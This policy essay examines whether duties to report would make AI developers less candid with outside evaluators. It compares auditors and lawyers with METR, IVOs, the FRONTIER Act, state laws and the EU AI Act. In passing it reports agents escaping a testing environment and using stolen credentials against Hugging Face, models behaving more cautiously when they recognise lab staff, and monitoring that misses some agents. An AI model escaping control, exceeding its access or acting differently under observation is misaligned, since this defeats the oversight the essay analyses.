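New Jersey provides a more realistic setting. Since 1984 its rules have required lawyers to tell the authorities when a client is about to commit a crime or fraud that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to cause substantial financial loss. Leslie Levin surveyed the state's lawyers about their responses to such clients in *Testing the Radical Experiment* (1994). Lawyers can say how they behaved when the rule applied, but they are poor judges of how candid their clients were, since they don't know what clients never told them. A better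 study would survey clients and compare New Jersey with a state that leaves disclosure to the lawyer's discretion. Still, New Jersey has kept the duty for four decades, which would be surprising if clients had stopped confiding in lawyers altogether.

Part 205 also provides a little evidence. According to Moser and Keller, lawyers and their corporate clients had generally accepted the duty to report inside the company by 2004, despite earlier warnings that employees would stop talking. They attributed this to the rule's similarity to existing state ethics standards. Acceptance is a loose measure of candour, and less than a year had passed. But Moser and Keller were arguing against noisy withdrawal, so they had good reason to mention a collapse in candour if they had seen one. Their main fear was reporting outside the company, which gives the client more to lose.

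### Auditors and bank supervisors

The volume of reports from Australian and South African auditors makes it hard to believe that clients hide everything reportable. Australian auditors file thousands of breach reports a year under a duty that their clients have long known about. Clients may still hide the worst breaches, however, because auditors can notice some breaches, such as accounts filed late, without being told about them.

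A change in the law would provide better evidence. If a country lowered its reporting threshold, researchers could check whether auditors proposed fewer corrections to the accounts, or had more trouble getting documents, than auditors of similar companies still under the old rule. Counting reports wouldn't show whether clients shared less, because the lower threshold would raise the count while any drop in sharing would reduce it.

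An auditor can also report that it is not getting the truth, as Ernst & Young did when it resigned from Super Micro. Nothing shows that Section 10A made Super Micro less open. But the episode suggests that if a duty does make clients more guarded, making obstruction itself reportable, as Australia does, could limit the damage. A client would then risk being reported for withholding information as well as for what it reveals. The auditor still has to notice the obstruction, so this works better when a client refuses a request than when it keeps quiet about facts nobody has mentioned.

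American banks keep their reports of suspicious transactions secret from the customer, so the customer cannot retaliate or become more careful because of a report. Customers who know that banks must report suspicious transactions can still avoid raising suspicion. An auditor of a single large company could hardly keep a serious report secret for long, because the regulator's questions would reveal it.

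Dario Amodei of Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a precedent for the embedded evaluators he proposed, noting that some banking supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and replies that Anthropic could revoke the evaluator's authority whenever it liked. A company can try to hide information from an evaluator it has invited, as a bank can from its supervisor, but it can also dismiss the evaluator, which a bank can't do. The evaluator therefore has a reason to be tactful even when no law requires it to report anything.

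### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

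*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang gave a different reason for her own dismissal. She said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

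Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

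The letter described current employees as "afraid to speak". If true, this would be a clear case of employees sharing less while the company still formally cooperated. But the evidence is limited. The three had just lost their jobs and were in dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who stayed. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings either, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a serious leak or ordinary cooperation with an evaluator.

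Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling information and still frighten colleagues who have done nothing wrong, if they cannot tell what counted as mishandling. Wang warned that others who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". An engineer who reads that before answering a question from METR may check with a lawyer first or give a shorter answer.

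The dismissals are weak evidence that reporting *duties* reduce sharing, because OpenAI had invited METR and no statute required METR to report to a regulator. They do show that an evaluator's sources can have reason to worry even without such a duty. A duty could give them more reason to worry, since an engineer's remark to METR might reach the government and cause the company much more trouble. It could also help, if the same law made answering the evaluator's questions a protected part of the engineer's job. Korbak essentially complained that he lacked this protection.

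A separate allegation is that OpenAI withheld facts. On September 9, weeks before news of the dismissals, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to the company about the Hugging Face incident. The letter cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit, in which METR and another organisation, Redwood, took part, and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. If that is true, OpenAI restricted an audit it had requested. It could have done so for fear of what METR might publish, but not for fear of a mandatory report to a regulator.

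The three researchers also wrote in their letter that they worried OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. A company is free to do either when the arrangement is voluntary.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The material included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic invited METR to do the review, and METR accepts no payment for its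 work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

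*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which METR, Anthropic's evaluator, had evidence that the public did not, so it is not an example of a client withholding facts from its evaluator. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic suspected that this was an overestimate, but also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

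METR was still able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Even without the underlying data, it is a very useful early warning for readers to learn that an informed outsider is more worried than the company was.

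With most of the best evidence removed, though, other scientists have to take more of METR's assessment on trust. Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, she wrote, it is very hard for anyone to judge whether an evaluator investigated well, and easier for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is also unsettled, so evaluators' conclusions rest on judgement calls that other scientists ought to be able to check.

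Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep private access as a way to handle information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is the candour argument again, but here the evaluator promises to keep only the evidence secret and can still announce its conclusions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. He also supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material.

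An earlier METR exercise suggests that subject matter affects how much a company redacts. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies made no other redactions important to its conclusions. The later assessment asked how quickly Anthropic's research was advancing, which its competitors would like to know. Fear of rivals therefore explains Anthropic's redactions at least as well as fear of regulators does. The pilot also let companies leave without public notice, so its published results cannot show how a company that disliked the process would have behaved.

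If clients worry mainly about rivals seeing their information, they might hold back less when reports go confidentially to a regulator than when they are made public. Anthropic could give the regulator figures it would never want OpenAI to read. But the company might still become more guarded if the regulator could use those figures to restrict its models. METR's experience doesn't show which way a company would react, because METR had no power to restrict anything and no legal duty to pass the figures on.

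### What voluntary access can test

METR's access to both companies was voluntary. OpenAI asked for an investigation, and Anthropic invited METR in. Amodei described Anthropic's later commitment to embedded evaluators as unilateral, but Anthropic also linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge differs from a statute that compels an evaluator to report what it finds. METR has also been wary of being compared to auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an undated post, said METR did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

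Neither case should therefore count as a failure of mandatory reporting, and both are poor guides to how open the companies would be under a reporting duty. Anthropic may have shared so much because it controlled what evidence METR published and, as Brinsa reports, could decline individual requests. A company without those protections might share only what the law required.

The cases also provide little evidence about evaluators who avoid knowledge. During its assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. There are ordinary reasons for that choice, such as time and the question METR was trying to answer. But if a future evaluator had to report every serious danger it found, the same choice would deserve more scrutiny, because a narrow scope would also keep it from finding dangers it had to report. A regulator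 could ask evaluators to record which tests they considered but left out, and why.

During voluntary assessments, evaluators could record how many requests a company declines, how many employees agree to an interview and how much evidence the company redacts. Researchers could then compare those figures before and after a reporting duty takes effect. Auditors and lawyers never collected such figures before their own duties began, which is one reason people have argued for so long about whether those duties make clients less candid.

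## Who checks frontier AI developers and what they must report

METR could examine Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies gave it access. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Most of the relevant US duties exist only in bills or have not taken effect. Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers, but it will not require one until January 2028.

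### Evaluators, auditors, verifiers and insurers

Four kinds of private intermediary check frontier AI developers or may do so soon:

- Voluntary evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research, test models or review a company's safety work under terms the company has agreed to.
- Statutory auditors would check every year whether a developer follows the safety plan it has published, usually called its frontier AI framework.
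- Licensed IVOs would judge whether that framework, and the developer's work under it, reduces the risk enough.
- Insurers would pay for some of the harm a model caused, so they would have their own reason to find out how dangerous it is.

An auditor and an IVO could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards once a model can do most of the work of designing a biological weapon. The developer keeps that promise, so the auditor reports that it complies. An IVO could still object that the safeguards start far too late.

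### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would use both auditors and IVOs, depending on a developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A developer would need an auditor each year if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also need an IVO if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

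The auditor may have access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and may restrict its note-taking. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the government.

It is less clear whether the government would see the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, only the redacted version on request. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which seems to include audit reports. Under either clause, the government would get the report from the developer rather than the auditor.

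An auditor that discovers an imminent danger has no duty to tell the government. The bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and an auditor might use that channel. But the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the bill does not protect an auditor that breaks it. The Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

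An IVO, by contrast, reports to the government directly:

1. At least every six months, it sends an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This must include any failure or material weakness it has identified and the corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, which the developer must pass on to the Under Secretary.
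3. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to send both of them a supplemental report.
4. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Unlike a company under Section 10A, an AI developer could not avoid a report by correcting the problem first, because the government receives the IVO's assessment at the same time as the developer. The bill is closer to South Africa's rule in this respect. But the seven-day and 72-hour deadlines share a weakness with Section 10A, because they start only when the IVO makes a determination and the bill doesn't limit how long that may take.

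The trigger for the 72-hour referral is also hard to apply because it can be read in two ways. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The bill defines such a risk as imminent if it is "present or impending". The literal wording covers any material risk that exists today, even if a disaster is unlikely this year, but an IVO that took "imminent" in its everyday sense would wait until a disaster looked close.

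The IVO must also find that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, which under the bill means the model's expected benefits do not outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage in the coming year, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the IVO expects benefits of $20 billion, it could find the safeguards adequate and have nothing to refer. Another IVO might agree about the danger but expect much smaller benefits, and so could find the safeguards inadequate. Auditors applying Section 10A have to judge whether an illegal act is material, but they don't have to weigh it against the good the client does.

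After a referral, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding. A developer that breaks an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day.

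The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to put problems in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry it out. An IVO that stays silent to keep a client could therefore lose its licence, and its other clients with it.

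Lawsuits would put much less pressure on an IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. This immunity protects an IVO that carelessly misses a danger as well as one that reports honestly, so the main reason for an IVO to be careful would have to be the risk of losing its licence.

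The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and it had moved no further by early September. Even if Congress passed it, warnings from IVOs could be about two years away. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, which would have up to six months to deliver its first assessment.

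The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among the laws this clause targets, so the country's first audit mandate could end before anyone learns whether it works.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its act, SB 315, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the duty covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The act takes effect on January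 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a shift from self-reporting by developers to independent verification. But urgent warnings still come from the developer. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

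The auditor might later find an incident that the developer failed to report. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on access to information and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. It is unclear from these summaries whether an auditor that finds something alarming must itself contact the state.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

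California's IVOs would have much less power than the federal ones. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and it does not give IVOs a right to see anything. A client may pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

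SB 813 would require an independent verification organization (IVO) to report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but the IVO would not have to tell anyone if it found a dangerous model at a client. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the bill a voluntary framework. A developer may still want an IVO's assessment because the bill would make it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence when someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.

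An earlier version of the bill, from July, would have set up a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it. The law Newsom signed has no commission and sets criteria for the IVOs instead of safety standards for the systems they check.

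Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may audit compliance with California's AI laws from January 1, 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must have no interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, and an auditor may not punish its employees for whistleblowing. These rules might expose an auditor that covered up for a client. But the audit report goes to the client, and the digest mentions no duty for auditors to warn the state about a client.

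Legislators also weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An early version barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to a frontier developer as soon as its audit ended.

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

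### The ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, a California legislator proposed AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to host embedded evaluators voluntarily, but the bill would not let a company choose its evaluator or go without one.

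The bill would also require developers themselves to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's existing law, SB 53, generally gives them 15 days. The new bill would cover more kinds of incident, too. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face, and that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

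California's Office of Emergency Services would gain the power to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make information about one public. An evaluator's warning could therefore lead to action under state law, as an IVO's could under the federal bill. The sponsor's summary does not explain what would require an evaluator to warn the state, or how quickly it would have to do so.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is formally co-sponsoring the bill and that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, much of the ASSURE Act would probably be unenforceable, but SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they mostly regulate auditors rather than developers.

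### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

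Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. So few organisations can do this work that developers might often meet the second condition honestly.

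The developer chooses the evaluator and passes any available reports to the AI Office. The evaluator has no duty to contact the AI Office. The developer must report serious incidents, and the deadline depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death.

The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts, chosen by the Commission rather than the developer, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Suspicion is a low threshold, similar to Australia's for company auditors, but the panel does not have to send an alert. Its members also work outside the companies. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but must already suspect a problem to know what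 to request.

### What happens when the intermediary leaves

Unlike the laws on company auditors, most of the AI texts have no rules on an intermediary's departure. The table compares the main arrangements. The FRONTIER Act and the ASSURE Act are still bills.

| Intermediary | Who chooses and pays it | What it may see | What it must report | Rule on departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it; METR takes no payment | What Anthropic agrees to share | Nothing, by law | None in law |
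| FRONTIER Act auditor | Developer chooses and pays | Whatever the audit reasonably needs | Annual findings, to the developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer chooses; bill has no explicit rule on who pays | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Regular assessments to the government; imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois auditor | Developer hires it | Act sets access rules | Annual audit results; direct duty to warn the state unclear | Unclear |
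| California IVO (SB 813) | Client may choose and pay | What the client agrees to share | Its own methods and funding, to the state each year | None |
| ASSURE Act evaluator | State assigns it; payment not in sponsor's summary | Works inside the developer; details not in summary | Not in sponsor's summary | Not in sponsor's summary |
| Evaluator under the EU code | Developer chooses | Enough to test the model | Findings reach the AI Office through the developer | None |

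The gap matters most for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, since they have the clearest duty to warn of any intermediary. Suppose an IVO sends a favourable assessment in January, becomes uneasy in February and resigns in March before reaching a firm conclusion. Without a determination, it has nothing to report. The developer hires another IVO, which sends its first assessment in July. The Under Secretary might learn of the change only from the new name on that assessment, and would not learn who ended the relationship or why.

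Other parts of the bill limit the damage. A very large developer could not go without an IVO for long, because it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The government would still have anything the first IVO had reported. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check earlier findings. But these provisions help much less if the Under Secretary doesn't know that the first IVO has left.

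Congress might not need to amend the bill to close the gap. The Under Secretary may make any rules reasonably necessary to oversee IVOs, and could probably use that power to require an IVO to report its own departure and the reasons within a few days. Under the ASSURE Act, the state would notice a departure more easily because it would have to assign a replacement.

The EU already has rules against shopping around for a certifier, though they apply to a different part of the AI industry. Private bodies certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems. Under Article 45 of the AI Act, a certifier that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate must tell its supervising authority and the other certifiers, so a company that fails with one can't assume the next won't know. A company applying for certification must also declare that it has not made the same application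 to another certifier.

That rule does not cover frontier models as such, and the law lets the developers of many high-risk systems assess their own systems. A version for IVOs would be fairly simple to write, but it would have to cover resignations and unfinished assessments as well as formal refusals, because an IVO with doubts might resign before it reached a decision.

### Who should choose the auditor

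Brundage and colleagues make the main case for deep, independent audits. They argue that requiring developers to publish more is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety and security details secret, and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. An auditor with secure access to confidential information can check a developer's claims without publishing it. At the highest level of assurance the paper describes, auditors would verify those claims continuously.

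Anthropic has proposed something similar, with more emphasis on what evaluators can tell the public. Its June 2026 legislative framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would require developers to hire at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review of the report. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but would otherwise be largely free to publish its concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review.

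This would make it harder for a developer to suppress a warning than under SB 813, because the evaluator could publish it without waiting for a regulator. The developer could still choose its evaluator. In an essay from the same month, Amodei went further and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails external tests, as aviation regulators do with unsafe aircraft.

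An article from the Institute for Law & AI objects to letting developers choose their own auditors and prefers mandatory insurance. The evidence of opinion shopping partly supports this objection. Licensing would exclude the worst IVOs, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of the rest. Supporters of audits can reply that the choice matters less if a strong regulator inspects the auditors' work, which is why Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent of the PCAOB. The disagreement is largely about whether supervision can make up for the auditor's dependence on the client.

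Insurance is meant to solve this by making the intermediary lose money if it misses a weakness, whereas an auditor would still collect its fee. An insurer that must pay $1 billion if a developer's model causes a catastrophe, and that estimates the chance at 1% a year, has to charge $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If its engineers find a weakness that raises the chance to 3%, that amount rises to $30 million, which gives the developer a good reason to fix the weakness. The developer could look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money on the developer being right.

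However, the incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer providing $1 billion of cover would lose the same amount in a $1 trillion catastrophe as in a $1 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to worry more about the larger one. Insurers also usually set prices from records of past losses, and none exist for the catastrophes legislators fear most, so an insurer might charge far too little or refuse to cover the risk at any price. If cover were compulsory and every insurer refused, the developer could not operate. Some supporters might welcome that, but it would give insurers a decision that legislators may want to keep.

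An insurer that finds a danger can raise the premium, demand changes or cancel the policy, and a regulator may hear of none of this. One solution comes from American trucking regulation, which requires insurers of many trucking companies to give the federal regulator 30 days' notice before cancelling a policy. The regulator then learns of the cancellation while the company is still insured. The notice need not explain why the insurer is cancelling, but a regulator with only a handful of frontier developers to watch could ask.

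## Whether the case holds for AI developers

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a clearer duty to report than auditors of American companies have. Its job would also be harder, because there is no agreed way to measure the dangers it would be looking for. The record of auditors and lawyers therefore applies to AI better for some of the six premises than for others.

### The six premises compared

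The premise that the intermediary sees serious misconduct (premise 1) is weaker for AI. Company auditors all check accounts against the same detailed rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, each organisation that wants an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The advocacy group Fathom likes this approach because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, warns that acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society vulnerable. Flexibility is meant to solve this problem, but it also means that two licensed IVOs could examine the same safeguards, each follow its approved plan, and disagree about whether anything was wrong.

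A model may behave differently when it is tested, a problem auditors don't face with a company's ledger. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

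An evaluator may also arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, an evaluator that first sees a model shortly before its release can't give early warning of what the model does inside the company before then.

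Whether a duty would make an AI auditor report (premise 2) depends partly on how many clients it has. Only about five developers are large enough to need an IVO. An IVO that worked for all five at equal fees would earn 20% of those fees from each, which is above the 10% or 15% at which other professions consider dependence on one client a concern. If three IVOs shared the five developers, at least one would have a single client. The threat of losing its licence would give an IVO a reason to report despite this dependence.

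Donations can free an evaluator from dependence on fees. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its work, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Gyges objects that METR is too close to the companies in other ways. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the legal standard of independence for accountants.

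A regulator could learn more from an auditor's departure in AI than in accounting (premise 3), since an official with ten developers to watch could call every auditor that left, but only if someone told the official about the departure. The public would find a departure harder to interpret, because nobody has recorded how often AI evaluators leave for ordinary reasons.

The scarcity of qualified evaluators makes opinion shopping harder (premise 4). In accounting, the PCAOB inspects more than 160 firms that audit public companies in a typical year, according to its *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. In AI, developers turn to the same few evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR has a team at Anthropic and is also among the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture,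 so the pool is growing.

Shopping for a lenient verifier will become easier as the market grows. Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", but Newton and colleagues found shopping for opinions on internal controls mainly in cities where audit firms competed hard. Competition among IVOs could produce better tests and lower prices, but it could also give developers a lenient option. If IVOs used different methods, a developer might be able to work out which was the most lenient before hiring one.

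Evaluators also depend more on the client for evidence than accountants do (premise 5). An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but almost nobody outside a developer can confirm what a model did during training. The FRONTIER Act would help by giving IVOs a legal right to records, systems and staff. An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see, so the government would learn of a refusal. It could also refer the refusal to the Attorney General.

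The premise that somebody acts in time (premise 6) is probably the weakest for AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. Some of the harm may also be permanent. A company can correct false accounts, and investors sometimes recover part of their losses, but a developer can't get a model back once thieves have copied it. In the bill's favour, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model while the developer was still using it only internally.

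The office receiving the warnings might not be ready for them. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions and authorises no money for the office. The registration fees it allows may cover only the cost of running a register of developers. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the agency that would have done most of this work, and gave it special powers to hire technical experts.

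Even an established regulator can become less active. The SEC filed 16 new enforcement actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal year 2026, 71% fewer than the year before, according to NYU Law. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. These figures don't show that the SEC ignored auditors' reports, and its enforcement director has said she cares more about the quality of investigations than their number. But auditors may consider the figures when deciding whether a report is worth the trouble.

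A duty to withdraw depends most on premises 3 and 4, which could be stronger in AI because there are few developers and evaluators. A regulator could easily follow up an AI auditor's resignation, and the client would have trouble undoing it. But the resignation would also do more damage to oversight, because the auditor would be hard to replace.

### Invented case 1: a serious weakness that is not imminent

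The following four cases are invented. In the first, the FRONTIER Act is in force. In February, an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring software misses a quarter of the AI agents working inside the company. The IVO thinks a disaster is unlikely this year but expects the gap to become more dangerous as the agents improve. It does not consider the risk imminent, so it does not make the 72-hour referral to the Secretary of Commerce.

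Because the IVO's January report was favourable, what it must do next depends on whether its view has changed. If it now thinks the developer's safeguards are inadequate, it has seven days to send the government a supplemental report. If it still thinks the model's benefits outweigh its risks, its earlier finding stands, and it can wait until its next regular report in July to report the weakness.

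Even if the IVO reports at once, the government can do little about the problem. The Under Secretary can order another assessment, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill penalises a developer that fails to answer its IVO's recommendations, but has no specific penalty for one that answers and then declines to follow them. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, though it is unclear whether developers or IVOs would have to take it.

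The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees it as a strength that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would keep officials from second-guessing specialists over every flaw. But an early warning is usually about a risk that isn't imminent yet, so the government would be least able to act on the earliest warnings.

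Requiring the IVO to resign would make matters worse. The developer could probably fix its monitoring software in a few weeks, and the IVO is the outsider best placed to check that it has.

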